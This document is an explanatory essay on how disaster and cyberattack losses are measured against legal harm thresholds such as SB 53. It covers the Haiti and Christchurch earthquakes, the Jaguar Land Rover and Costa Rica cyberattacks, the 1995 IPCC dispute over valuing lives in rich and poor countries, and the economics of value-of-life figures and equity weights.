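The January 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed 223,000 people according to HumanProgress' *A Safer World*, close to the Haitian government's early count. Other estimates range from 46,000, in a report for the American aid agency USAID, to 316,000, the government's later figure. Haiti's government and international agencies estimated about $4.3 billion in destroyed property and about $3.5 billion in lost output and extra costs, which together slightly exceeded the country's GDP for the previous year.

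The February 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 185 people. New Zealand's Treasury estimated that rebuilding after this and the other earthquakes around the city in 2010 and 2011 would cost about NZ$40 billion (roughly US$32 billion), or about a fifth of the country's GDP.

Haiti therefore had about 50,000 deaths per billion dollars of property damage, while Christchurch had about six. Even the lowest estimate of Haiti's death toll gives more than 10,000 deaths per billion dollars. Damage per person also differed about as much as the World Bank's wealth figures suggest. The roughly three million people affected by the Haitian earthquake lost an average of about $1,400 of property each. For the roughly 560,000 residents of the region around Christchurch, the average was about $57,000.

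But the two earthquakes differed in more than income. Haiti's had a magnitude of 7.0 and Christchurch's 6.2, so Haiti's released about 16 times as much energy. It also struck next to a city several times as large. Christchurch's was shallow and very close to the city centre, which made the shaking worse than is usual for its magnitude. New Zealand enforced a strict building code and Haiti didn't. Another New Zealand earthquake, about as strong as Haiti's, affected 300,000 people in 2010 but killed nobody, which UNISDR credits to codes and preparedness. The code did not protect everyone in Christchurch in 2011, when 115 of the 185 victims died in a single office building.

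Insurance also affected the damage figures. Most owners in Christchurch had insurance, so claims recorded much of the loss at the cost of rebuilding to modern standards. Few Haitian households had insurance, so assessors had to estimate what their homes were worth.

Both earthquakes passed both triggers, and even in Haiti the property damage was more than four times the amount needed. The bias in the damage trigger doesn't change whether disasters this large qualify. It matters for smaller events and for events that kill few people, which include most cyberattacks.

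### Two cyberattacks

In late August 2025, hackers broke into the systems of Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker owned by India's Tata Motors. Its factories stayed shut for more than a month (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British non-profit of industry specialists, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion ($2.55 billion), Pearson reported for Reuters. The centre's model gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. *Computer Weekly* reported that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations.

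The total is well above $1 billion, but it is not a total of property damage. The centre adds up costs such as lost business at the victim and its suppliers, the emergency response, and the rebuilding of computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. The news site BusinessCloud reports that lost manufacturing output made up most of the loss. That leaves less than $1.3 billion for everything else, some of which is probably also lost sales. On a strict reading of SB 53, the costliest cyberattack in British history may well have fallen short of the damage trigger.

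In April 2022 Conti, a Russian-speaking gang that locks computer systems and demands a ransom, broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry. The government shut down its online tax and customs systems, and importers and exporters went back to paper forms. In May the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency. Another attack at the end of that month hit the public health service, which had to reschedule thousands of appointments.

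Early estimates of Costa Rica's losses came from business groups and varied widely. The press often repeated a figure of about $30 million a day in lost trade and production. This is much less reliable than the British estimate because it came from the industries that were losing money rather than from an outside body, and the daily loss probably fell once companies had worked out how to clear goods on paper. At a constant $30 million a day, losses would have reached $1 billion after 34 days. As with Jaguar Land Rover, hardly any of that would have been damage to property.

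The comparison changes when losses are measured as a share of GDP. The Jaguar Land Rover attack cost about 0.07% of British GDP. Costa Rica's GDP was a little under $70 billion in 2022, so at $30 million a day the country lost the same share in less than two days. A month at that rate would cost $900 million, or 1.3% of GDP, and still fall below the threshold. The same share of British GDP would be about $47 billion.

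Costa Rica was an upper-middle-income country of about five million people, and a billion-dollar threshold is much harder to reach in countries with smaller economies. In the Gambia, where GDP is about $2.5 billion, an attack would have to cost 40% of a year's output to reach it.

An attack that spreads across borders can reach the damage trigger more easily, because the trigger applies to the incident's total losses. The WannaCry malware infected computers in about 150 countries in 2017, and *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites a high-end estimate of $10 billion for its cost. If losses everywhere count, damage in rich countries can push such an incident past the trigger, and its victims in poor countries are then legally counted as part of a catastrophe. The bias mainly affects attacks confined to poor or small countries.

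### How researchers reached $500 billion a year

Most cybercrime consists of small thefts and frauds. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They wrote their report for GovAI, an AI policy research group, to help AI companies judge how much damage their models might add. Earlier estimates ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Two of the new estimate's three parts come from surveys in rich countries.

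About $200 billion of the total is losses to businesses and institutions, and it starts from a British government survey of 2,180 businesses in 2025. Of these, 43% reported a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of that group suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or corrupted software. Their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three numbers and converting to dollars gives about $726 per British business, including those that lost nothing. Lukosiute and colleagues then multiplied this by:

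- 3, because the survey asked about the cost of only the worst incident;
- 1.4 million, the number of British businesses with employees;
- 1.8, to include government bodies, since public spending is about 44% of British GDP;
- 32, because world GDP is about 32 times British GDP.

The result is about $175 billion, which they round up to $200 billion. They call the factor of 3 a "subjective judgement". The survey's cost figures also cover fewer than 80 large firms, so the average could change a good deal depending on whether the sample included a giant employer.

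Losses to individuals make up another $200 billion. This figure comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which covered six kinds of crime, including card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. Lukosiute and colleagues scaled these losses up to the world as well. The last $100 billion is spending on defence. Market research firms put yearly cybersecurity spending at roughly $200 billion, but Lukosiute and colleagues counted only half of it because they assumed the other half goes on cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes.

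Scaling by GDP is the estimate's weak point for comparing rich and poor countries, because it assumes that losses are proportional to output everywhere. The estimate therefore cannot show whether poor countries lose a larger or smaller share of their output than rich ones. Low-income countries produce about half a percent of world GDP, so the method assigns them about half a percent of the damage, or $2.5 billion a year among some 700 million people. Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold and call for comparable data from more countries.

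The same assumption, that damage follows GDP, also affects how much extra crime it takes to reach a threshold. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 0.2% increase in cybercrime worldwide would add $1 billion of damage. Nobody could observe that increase directly, because it is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the baseline. Under the GDP assumption, cybercrime in low-income countries would have to rise by 40% to add $1 billion of damage there.

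None of these figures corresponds to the damage trigger in state law. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the estimate covers a whole year and includes defence spending, while SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident. The paper uses the $500 billion only as an order of magnitude. The estimate also leaves out lost revenue during business shutdowns, citizens' loss of access to public services, and deaths. Those categories would account for most of the cost of the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Costa Rica.

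### How far the death trigger makes up for the damage trigger

Poor places are at a disadvantage only when an event passes neither trigger but would have passed the damage trigger somewhere richer. The death trigger gives them a good deal of protection when events kill people. At UNISDR's average death rates, a disaster has to strike an area with about 390,000 people to kill 51 of them in a low-income country, compared with 2.8 million in a high-income country. This advantage is smaller than the one rich places have on the damage trigger, where the World Bank's figures gave a ratio of 68 to 1 at market rates. But the two ratios don't have to balance, because an event needs to pass only one trigger.

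The death trigger gives no such protection against cyberattacks that stop payments, customs or tax collection without hurting anyone. It also fails for disasters like Erika, where the population is so small that even a high death rate means few deaths. In both cases, a loss can be severe for the people who bear it and still not meet the threshold.

Droughts are a harder case because they do kill many people, but according to EM-DAT, those deaths usually go unreported. The drought in Syria left 16.2 million people in need of help in 2025, more than any other disaster that year, but it was not among the year's ten deadliest or ten costliest disasters. Researchers later estimated that about 71,100 more people than normal died in Somalia over 30 months of drought and famine between 2021 and 2024, and around 40% of them were children under five.

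## What was the IPCC's 1995 dispute about the value of a life?

In 1994, seven researchers working for the IPCC estimated the damage from climate change in dollars, including deaths, which disaster databases such as EM-DAT record separately from financial losses. They assigned a dollar value to each expected death, lower in poor countries than in rich ones, and added the result to the cost of flooded land and lost crops. The total was between 1.5 and 2 percent of world product, and several governments refused to accept it.

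### How the economists reached their figure

The IPCC reorganised its Working Group III in November 1992 and asked it to assess the social and economic aspects of climate change for the panel's second assessment report. Like the other working groups, it was supposed to review published research, not do its own or recommend policies. One chapter dealt with "social costs", meaning the damage that greenhouse gases do. David Pearce, an environmental economist at University College London, led the chapter's authors, who came from Europe, India and the United States.

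The IPCC chapter's authors had few studies to review and had written several of them. *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change* (Meyer and Cooper, 1995) traces the chapter's regional figures entirely to two of its authors, Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol. Aubrey Meyer and Tony Cooper belonged to the Global Commons Institute, a small London campaign group that became the chapter's most persistent critic.

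Fankhauser estimated what a year of climate damage would cost the 1988 economy if atmospheric carbon dioxide had already doubled and the world were 2.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. He covered about a dozen kinds of damage, including sea defences, lost wetlands, smaller harvests, extra electricity for cooling, and deaths from heat and storms. Some of these have market prices. Economists value most of the others by willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give up for a benefit. It therefore depends on what that person has.

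Economists value deaths using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a group would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death among them. It is not the price of a particular person. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, gives an example. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to lower their risk of dying by one in 100,000, the VSL is $1 million, the total they would pay to prevent one death on average.

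Fankhauser's VSLs ranged from about $100,000 for poorer countries to $1.5 million for the richest. In the example, people in the poorer countries would pay $1 each for the cut in risk and people in the richest would pay $15. A poor person may want the protection just as much but has less money to pay for it. Countries in between got intermediate values, and *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World* (Lean 1995) gives £180,000, or roughly $290,000, for the former Soviet Union. Tol used $3 million for rich countries.

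Fankhauser estimated damage of $270 billion a year, with $181 billion in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and $89 billion in the rest of the world. The OECD had just under 20% of the world's people, so its estimated damage per person was about eight times as high as elsewhere.

The chapter's estimate of losses, 1.5 to 2 percent of world product, was the range of the authors' best guesses and did not include the uncertainty in each guess. Estimated losses were 1 to 1.5 percent of national product in the OECD and 2 to 9 percent outside it, so poor countries lost a larger share of their product, though less in dollars.

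### Nath's letter

India made the first formal complaint. On 24 March 1995, just before the countries that had signed the UN climate convention held their first conference in Berlin, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to his counterparts in other governments. He called the global cost-benefit work "absurd and discriminatory" and wanted it purged from the process. The Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995) reproduces the letter in full.

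In his letter, Nath criticized the economists for valuing deaths unequally, and he rejected the idea that the money value of people's lives should be proportional to their incomes. He also criticized them for expressing their damage estimates in US dollars without using purchasing power parity, which he thought made developing countries' losses look too small.

Nath also argued that developing countries had done nothing to cause the problem, yet rich countries were disregarding their own past emissions. He thought the analysis was already shaping the negotiations. Rich countries wanted to meet some of their commitments by paying for emission cuts in poorer countries, under a scheme called Joint Implementation. Supporters argued that the scheme was cost-effective, but Nath believed their case rested on the disputed figures.

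By July the press had the chapter's draft summary, and Lean reported in a British Sunday newspaper that governments were expected to approve it within days. The documents he saw included an admission that the calculations were "controversial" and reflected discrimination against the less well off. Sir Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, called the calculations "ludicrous" and had already protested to the IPCC's leaders.

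Michael Grubb, who headed the energy and environment programme at the Royal Institute of International Affairs, thought nobody could yet make an accurate estimate. He thought the true cost might be anything from almost nothing to 25 percent of world product, and that the range of 1.5 to 2 percent was "ridiculously definite". His criticism would have applied even if the authors had valued every life the same. Meyer accused them of seeming to endorse "the economics of genocide".

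### The deadlock in Geneva

Working Group III met in Geneva from 24 to 28 July 1995 to approve its summary for policymakers, a short text that governments agree on. According to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors. Cuba rejected the text outright, and Brazil lodged a formal protest.

The journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reported that the objecting delegations wanted a single value for every life, preferably the higher one. IPCC rules required the summary to reflect the chapter. The governments would not accept such a summary, and the authors would not change the chapter, so the meeting ended without agreement. The working group arranged to meet again in Montreal in October.

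The critics also worried about how governments would use the damage total. Meyer pointed out that the chapter put the damage at 1.5 to 2 percent of world product, while cutting emissions enough to prevent it would supposedly cost more than 2 percent. A finance minister could conclude that doing little was cheaper. David Pearce denied that his work was a case for inaction. He said the chapter gave ample reason to act and that he had often called for action himself. The IPCC did not allow the authors to recommend policies.

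### What the authors replied

David Pearce told the magazine *New Scientist* that his team would not revise the chapter or apologise for it, and that this was "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". He suggested that the IPCC could leave the chapter out if governments could not accept it.

His substantive replies were more careful. He said the values came from assessments of what communities were willing and able to pay to avoid a risk of death. A common value might be legitimate, he said, but the IPCC had not asked his team for one. He saw no scientific basis for giving every life the highest value, and he said that using an average instead would not change the overall conclusions much.

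The last reply is correct about the total, but it leaves out how each region's share changes. Suppose climate change kills 100 people in rich countries, valued at $1.5 million each, and 900 in poor countries, valued at $100,000 each. The deaths add up to $240 million, of which the poor countries' share is $90 million, or 38%. Valuing every death at the average, $240,000, leaves the total unchanged but raises the poor countries' share to 90%, the same as their share of the deaths. Valuing every death at $1.5 million would raise the total to $1.5 billion, more than six times as much. The delegations in Geneva wanted every death valued at the rich-country figure, while David Pearce defended the unequal values by pointing out that using the average gives the same total.

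Fankhauser and Tol replied at greater length in a comment that Meyer and Cooper printed with their own paper. They did not object to using a global average to estimate world damage. But they thought it made little sense to value everything at rich-country prices, since a sea wall in India would be built by Indian workers at Indian wages, even if the United States paid for it. They argued that if the distribution of income was unfair, the remedy was to give poor regions more weight when adding up the losses, not to change the values themselves.

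Meyer and Cooper had argued that economists should have asked what compensation people would accept for being harmed, instead of what they would pay to avoid it. Climate change imposes a loss on people who mostly did not cause it, and income does not limit the compensation a person can demand. Fankhauser and Tol answered that these demands also depend on income, because $1,000 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Asking about compensation might give higher figures everywhere, but not equal ones. They seem right on that point. Meyer and Cooper also made a better, ethical argument for equal values. They wrote that if a theory produces different values for people of different nationalities, that only shows the theory does not apply.

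Meyer also objected that the estimates assumed poor countries would still be poor when carbon dioxide had doubled, in the middle of the 21st century, while other parts of the IPCC's work assumed they would grow richer. Richer people would pay more to avoid risks, so even by the economists' own method, the values placed on future lives in those countries should have been higher. Fankhauser and Tol acknowledged that their studies imposed a future climate on the present economy, and said that research on future economies was too preliminary for the IPCC to use.

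### The complaint about exchange rates

Nath's two complaints both concern low figures for poor countries, but fixing one would not fix the other. If the economists had converted every sum at purchasing power parity, people in poor countries would still have had lower incomes and therefore lower VSLs. Valuing every life equally would not have stopped the exchange rate from affecting the value of a lost harvest.

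The exchange-rate problem also differed from the one Nath described. Fankhauser, Tol and David Pearce told Meyer and Cooper that they had adjusted the damage in developing countries for local prices but had then divided it by national products that they had not adjusted. Meyer and Cooper called this plain wrong arithmetic and showed its effect on the figure for China. Fankhauser put China's damage at $16.7 billion in local purchasing power. That was 4.7% of China's 1988 output at market exchange rates ($356 billion), but only 0.7% of its output in local purchasing power ($2,431 billion).

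The error had therefore made poor countries' losses look larger as a share of their economies. After the correction, estimated losses were about 0.9% of output for developing countries as a whole and 1.6% for the OECD, so the poorer group appeared to suffer less on both measures. Meyer and Cooper thought the inflated percentages had given the whole method false credibility by making it seem to reflect how hard poor countries would be hit.

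In an online discussion, Tol called the mistake "a slip in the literature" that many reviews had missed, and said the IPCC could not correct the literature. Meyer and Cooper replied that Tol, Fankhauser and David Pearce had written that literature and could correct it themselves. Fankhauser and Tol were less apologetic in their printed comment. They argued that there was no single right way to express the figures, because the damage included things with no market price and national product did not, and they promised adjusted figures soon.

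### The Institute's recalculation

In September 1995 Meyer and Cooper published their own estimate. They started from Fankhauser's $270 billion and changed one group of assumptions at a time. The table gives their central figures for the year 2050, in 1988 dollars adjusted for local prices.

| Assumption added at each step | OECD | Other countries | World | Share of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
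| Fankhauser's original estimate | $181 billion | $89 billion | $270 billion | 1.3% |
| Warming of 3°C instead of 2.5°C | $325 billion | $160 billion | $485 billion | 2.3% |
| Every life valued at $1.5 million | $325 billion | $514 billion | $838 billion | 4.0% |
| All other damage valued at OECD rates | $325 billion | $1,217 billion | $1,542 billion | 7% |
| Malnutrition, malaria and costs to migrants added | $387 billion | $10,830 billion | $11,217 billion | 53% |

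The extra warming came from feedbacks that climate models left out and from cuts in sulphur pollution, which has a cooling effect. After allowing for uncertainty, Meyer and Cooper estimated the damage at 12 to 130 percent of world product.

Valuing lives equally raised the world total by about 70%, less than the dispute might suggest. Fankhauser had counted only deaths from heat and storms, and Meyer and Cooper's calculations imply that he expected 120,000 to 140,000 of these a year outside the OECD.

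The last row mostly reflects an assumed five million extra deaths a year from malnutrition, half the number that Hohmeyer and Gaertner forecast in a 1992 report for the European Commission. At $1.5 million each, those deaths come to $7.5 trillion, nearly all of what the last step adds before the adjustment for extra warming. Fankhauser and Tol considered the malnutrition and malaria forecasts huge overestimates, given more sophisticated studies.

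Both estimates multiply the number of deaths by the value of each one, so it is hard to say which factor accounts for the difference between the two totals. At $100,000 each, the same five million deaths would still cost $500 billion, nearly twice Fankhauser's whole total. So leaving out deaths from hunger mattered a great deal, even at the economists' own values. According to Meyer and Cooper, the chapter included a warning that indirect effects on health could far exceed direct ones, but its estimate put no value on them.

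Some of the Institute's other inputs were weak. To estimate the cost of catching malaria, Meyer and Cooper asked a small sample of British people what lump sum they would accept for the added risk. The answers ranged from £5,000 to £1 million, and Meyer and Cooper used the most common answer, £50,000, for every case in the world.

Fankhauser and Tol also complained that the two totals were not comparable, because the Institute assumed more warming. They guessed that the Institute's central figure would fall to around 30% of world product at 2.5°C. Meyer and Cooper's model gives about 40%, still at least twenty times the chapter's estimate.

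### What the IPCC published

Later accounts disagree about how the dispute ended. Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?* (2007), a blog post on international policy, says the IPCC authors redid the analysis. The documents from 1995 suggest instead that governments changed the summary and the estimates stayed in the chapter.

David Pearce told *New Scientist* in August that the chapter was complete. A few weeks later Fankhauser and Tol described it as final and awaiting adoption, after revisions in the ordinary IPCC review. In October the working group approved a new summary in Montreal. On 11 December a British minister answered an MP who wanted Britain to oppose any material that valued rich and poor lives differently (Hansard, 1995). The minister replied that the approved summary already reflected reservations about this, but he didn't claim that anyone had removed the material.

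The best evidence on the dispute is the IPCC's approved *Summary for Policymakers*, in which governments agreed that there was "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" or how to add them up across countries. They acknowledged that almost none of the studies reviewed had valued lives or other damage in developing countries at the rich-country level. They added that the value of life "has meaning beyond monetary valuation", and that societies may want to preserve life in an equal way.

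According to the summary, using a global average value for every life could leave the total unchanged while markedly raising the developing world's share, much as David Pearce had said. Using the rich-country value would increase the damage "several times", a larger increase than Meyer and Cooper's own for lives alone. Methods that adjusted for differences in income would probably give higher estimates "than those presented in this report". That last phrase shows that the report's figures had not already been redone with equal values.

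The summary omits the 1.5 to 2 percent range and the individual VSLs. Governments settled for "a few per cent of world GDP", with considerably higher losses for developing countries as a share of their output. They warned that they could not tell from the literature how uncertain this estimate was, and they left the exchange-rate dispute out of the main text.

The chapter kept its method and numbers, but the objecting governments got the summary, the only part most officials would read, to state that the method was disputed and how equal values would change the result. Global Dashboard describes the summary fairly, since it did change between July and October, but wrongly places the showdown at the Berlin conference in April. Governments blocked the text in Geneva in July.

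### The 2001 and 2007 assessments

The IPCC returned to the value of life in its next assessment, in 2001, contrary to Global Dashboard's claim that nobody has dared to touch the subject in an IPCC report since the 1995 dispute. The 2001 report notes that the VSL is generally lower in poor countries, but that many analysts consider it unacceptable to apply different values in a policy that the international community has to decide together. In such cases, analysts apply an average VSL to everyone.

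The IPCC's 2001 report cited a 1998 estimate by Eyre and colleagues that put the world average value of a statistical life (VSL) at about one million euros, then worth about the same in dollars. They started from European and American VSLs and gave more weight to what people on low incomes would pay. Before allowing for inflation, the result is about ten times the lowest value in the 1995 dispute and a third of the highest, Tol's $3 million. It is also lower than the rich-country value, which the delegations in Geneva had wanted used for everyone. The report said the average "may" reflect the equal value of lives from a global point of view, and left room for countries to treat national decisions differently.

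The IPCC's wording was firmer by 2007. *Issues related to the valuation of non-market aspects*, part of that year's fourth assessment, says the 2001 report recommended that studies using values of a statistical life apply uniform weights based on average world income per person, "in order to treat all human beings as equal".

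## How can losses of rich and poor people be added up?

The IPCC's later advice, to give every life one average value, answers only part of the question that governments left open in 1995. Disasters also destroy houses, harvests and savings, and an average value of life doesn't help anyone compare a $1,000 loss to a farmer in Mali with the same loss to a dentist in Zurich. Economists use two tools to add up losses across incomes. The VSL converts deaths into money, and an equity weight multiplies losses so that a dollar lost by a poor person counts for more than a dollar lost by a rich one. Each formula contains an exponent, and whether a poor person's life counts for more or less than a rich person's depends on which exponent is larger.

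### Where a VSL comes from

The IPCC's example takes as given that each person would pay $10 for a tiny cut in risk. People rarely buy cuts in risk directly, so economists usually have to infer what they would pay from other evidence.

One method estimates the VSL from wages. Suppose a dangerous job kills one more worker in 10,000 each year than a safe one, and pays $960 a year more. Ten thousand workers in the dangerous job together receive an extra $9.6 million for one extra death, so their VSL is $9.6 million. The other method surveys people about what they would pay for a safer road, for example. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, prefer wages because workers actually accept the money, and their figure for the United States is $9.6 million. The World Bank and the OECD used surveys and arrived at $3.8 million and $3.0 million,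 respectively. Their reference populations had lower incomes than Americans, but that explains only part of the gap.

Most countries have no reliable study of either kind, so analysts borrow a VSL from a country that has one and adjust it for income:

VSL = reference VSL × (income ÷ reference income)^η

The exponent η (eta) is the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by one percent. If a country has a tenth of another country's income, its VSL is a tenth of the other's at an elasticity of 1 and about a third at an elasticity of 0.5.

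Viscusi and Masterman collected 953 wage-based estimates from 68 studies. They found an elasticity of about 0.5 within the United States and 1.1 elsewhere, though the second figure is also consistent with a true value of 1. The evidence from outside the United States is thin, with 190 estimates from 13 countries, of which only India and Pakistan are not high-income. These estimates averaged $15.6 million, more than the American average of $13.0 million, even though the foreign workers earned less. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this to researchers using American figures as a benchmark and not publishing lower results.

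The table gives their average VSL for each group of countries, based on an American VSL of $9.6 million. The last column uses an elasticity of two, which is within the range they found for the lowest VSLs in their data. The high-income figure in that column is calculated from their formula.

| Country group | Elasticity 0.52 | Elasticity 1.0 | Elasticity 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | $931,000 | $107,000 | $1,000 |
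| Lower-middle income | $1.9 million | $420,000 | $18,000 |
| Upper-middle income | $3.3 million | $1.2 million | $157,000 |
| High income | $7.8 million | $6.4 million | $4.3 million |

The American elasticity gives implausible results for the poorest countries. It implies a VSL of $931,000 in the low-income group, where average income is about $620 a year. A typical person there would pay $93, or 15% of a year's income, to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of dying, while an American would pay about $960, or less than 2%. At an elasticity of two, the person on $620 would pay ten cents, which is also hard to believe. At an elasticity of one, both would pay the same share of their income.

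Masterman and Viscusi later did the same with survey evidence in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* and got similar results. They estimate an elasticity of about 0.55 for affluent countries and 1.0 for poorer ones, meaning those with a VSL below $2 million or an average income below $3,212.

David Pearce (2003), in *The Social Cost of Carbon and Its Policy Implications*, wrote that the income elasticity of people's willingness to pay to avoid climate damage was more likely 0.3 to 0.4 than one. In 1995, his own team had defended valuing a death at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in the poorest. With an elasticity of one, those values imply that incomes differ by a factor of 15. With the same income gap and an elasticity of 0.35, the lower value would be about $580,000.

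### Why a poor person's dollar counts for more

Someone who lives on $1,000 a year and loses $100 may go without medicine. Someone who lives on $10,000 and loses $100 probably puts off buying a phone. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility: the more money people have, the less an extra dollar adds to their well-being. A common way to write it is

U = Y^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε), or U = log Y when ε = 1

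where U is well-being, Y is income and ε (epsilon) sets how fast a dollar loses its value as income rises. An extra dollar then adds Y^(−ε) to a person's well-being. To get back from well-being to money, an analyst divides by what a dollar adds for someone at a chosen reference income, often the world average, written Ȳ. The result is the equity weight:

weight = (Ȳ ÷ Y)^ε

If the reference income is $5,000 and ε is one, a dollar lost by the person on $1,000 counts as $5, and a dollar lost by the person on $10,000 counts as 50 cents. If ε is two, they count as $25 and 25 cents. *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change* (Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, 2007) describes the range of possible values. When ε is zero, every dollar counts the same, and when ε is one, equal percentage losses count the same. As ε approaches infinity, only what happens to the poorest person matters.

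Choosing ε is difficult. Pearce reviewed three kinds of evidence. How people save suggests a value close to one, British tax rates imply 1.2 to 1.4, and laboratory experiments give about 4. He rejected the high values by imagining a rich country with ten times the income of a poor one. At ε = 1, a dollar is worth ten times as much to the poor country, which he thought feasible. At ε = 2 it is worth 100 times as much, and at ε = 4, 10,000 times. He settled on a range of 0.5 to 1.2. The American government's later figure was 1.4.

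Anthoff and colleagues think evidence of how people and governments behave cannot settle how to weigh the losses of rich and poor people. How people treat risk and saving may show how quickly extra money matters less to them as they get richer, but a society may care more or less about the gap between rich and poor than this would imply. Tax codes and foreign aid budgets show what governments have chosen, but those choices may be unfair.

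Johansson-Stenman (2000), in *On the Value of Life in Rich and Poor Countries*, uses one number for how fast money loses value to an individual and another for how much society dislikes inequality in well-being itself. If the first is 0.5, an analyst who only adds up well-being uses weights with a power of 0.5. An analyst who adds up the logarithm of each person's well-being, and so gives priority to the worse off, uses a power of one. Two people can therefore use the same weights for different reasons. Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson have developed weights for health policy that also include both concerns.

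Weighting losses by income can lower the total as well as raise it. Pearce took a version of Fankhauser's climate estimate with $216 billion of damage in rich countries and $106 billion in poor ones, an unweighted total of $322 billion. He set incomes at $10,000 and $1,110 and used the world average of $3,333 as the reference. At ε = 0.5 the total fell to $307 billion, because weighting reduced rich countries' losses by more than it increased poor countries' losses. The total rose to $390 billion at ε = 1 and $600 billion at ε = 1.5.

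### When every life gets the same weighted value

The two formulas combine in one line. A life's weighted value is its VSL times its equity weight:

weighted VSL = reference VSL × (Y ÷ reference income)^η × (Ȳ ÷ Y)^ε

Collecting the terms that contain a person's own income Y gives

weighted VSL = K × Y^(η−ε)

where K contains only the reference VSL, the two reference incomes and the exponents, so it is the same for everyone. If the VSL is proportional to income (η = 1) and the power of the weight is also one (ε = 1), then Y^0 = 1 and income drops out. Every life has the weighted value K, which in this case equals the VSL of a person on income Ȳ. The VSL falls in proportion to income, the weight rises in the same proportion, and the two cancel.

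Fankhauser, Tol and David Pearce published work on this in 1997, two years after the dispute. The IPCC relied on it in 2001 to conclude that an analyst who gives everyone the average value is implicitly using weights with a power of one. The disputed chapter had shown how to introduce equity weights, as Pearce pointed out in 2003, but its damage totals did not include them.

Lives come out equal whenever the exponents match, even if neither is one. When they differ, the ratio between a rich person's weighted value and a poor person's is their income ratio raised to the power η − ε. With incomes 15 times apart and an elasticity of one, these are the results:

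- at ε = 0.5, the rich person's life still counts for almost four times as much;
- at ε = 1, the two count the same;
- at ε = 1.4, the poor person's life counts for about three times as much.

The last case follows from treating money as worth much more to the poor, though it may look odd. If an extra dollar matters that much to people with little, they must value safety very highly to give up a given share of their income for it. Anyone who finds this conclusion unacceptable has a reason to choose a lower ε or to doubt that the elasticity is one.

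Weighting can also count the same adjustment twice. Anthoff and colleagues cite a warning by the economist James Mirrlees that estimated prices for things without a market may already reflect the distribution of income. American agencies use one VSL for all Americans, though rich Americans would pay more for safety than poor ones. An analyst who applied a weight of 2.6 to that uniform VSL for people on half the typical income would unintentionally count their lives 2.6 times as much as other people's.

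### Eleven thousand deaths

The total depends heavily on these choices. Suppose an event kills 1,000 people in the richest countries and 10,000 in the poorest. At the 1995 values of $1.5 million and $100,000 per death, the losses are $1.5 billion and $1 billion, or $2.5 billion in all. The poorest countries have 91% of the deaths but 40% of the total loss. Valuing every death at $1.5 million would raise the total to $16.5 billion.

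Several different averages can be calculated, and each lies between these. The third row of the table is calculated as if one person in six lived in the richest countries and the rest in the poorest.

| Value given to every death | Total |
|---|---|
| $100,000, the lowest value | $1.1 billion |
| $227,000, the average over the people who died | $2.5 billion |
| $333,000, the average over everyone alive | $3.7 billion |
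| $800,000, midway between the two values | $8.8 billion |
| $1 million, the world average that the IPCC cited in 2001 | $11 billion |
| $1.5 million, the highest value | $16.5 billion |

Only the average over the people who died leaves the total unchanged, as David Pearce said in 1995 that an average would. But it makes the value of a life depend on who else died. If the same event had killed 5,000 people in each group, the average would have been $800,000. An average over the whole population avoids this problem. The IPCC's $1 million is three times the population average here because it does not come from the 1995 values.

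Analysts can make these totals as large or as small as they like by changing the reference income. But that choice doesn't affect a comparison of costs and benefits, as long as they weight the costs in the same way. In the next table, people in the richest countries have $30,000 a year and people in the poorest have $2,000. The power is one, and a policy costing $5 billion would prevent all 11,000 deaths.

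| Reference income | Weighted value of the deaths | Weighted cost if rich countries pay | Weighted cost if poor countries pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, $30,000 | $16.5 billion | $5 billion | $75 billion |
| World average, $6,667 | $3.7 billion | $1.1 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Poor, $2,000 | $1.1 billion | $0.3 billion | $5 billion |

In every row, the benefit is 3.3 times the cost if rich countries pay and less than a quarter of the cost if poor countries pay. An unweighted comparison would reject the policy in both cases, because the $2.5 billion benefit is less than the $5 billion cost. Azar (1999), in *Weight factors in cost-benefit analysis of climate change*, likewise found that different weights gave very different damage totals but the same best level of emission cuts. The choice of reference income matters when people use the total by itself, for instance by dividing it by world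 product or comparing it with an unweighted cost. Anthoff and colleagues found that this choice could change a climate damage estimate by two orders of magnitude.

### Whose money and whose preferences

The best argument for using unadjusted willingness to pay applies when people pay for their own protection. Suppose a safety measure costs each person in a poor village $50 a year and cuts their yearly risk of dying by one in 10,000. At a VSL of $1.5 million, that reduction is valued at $150 per person, which is more than the measure costs. At a VSL of $100,000, it is valued at only $10. The villagers would rather spend the $50 on food or school fees, so an official who uses the higher, rich-country value makes them worse off by their own judgement. A safety rule that raises the price of a consumer product can harm poorer buyers in the same way, a point that *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional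 Weights* takes from a 2004 work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

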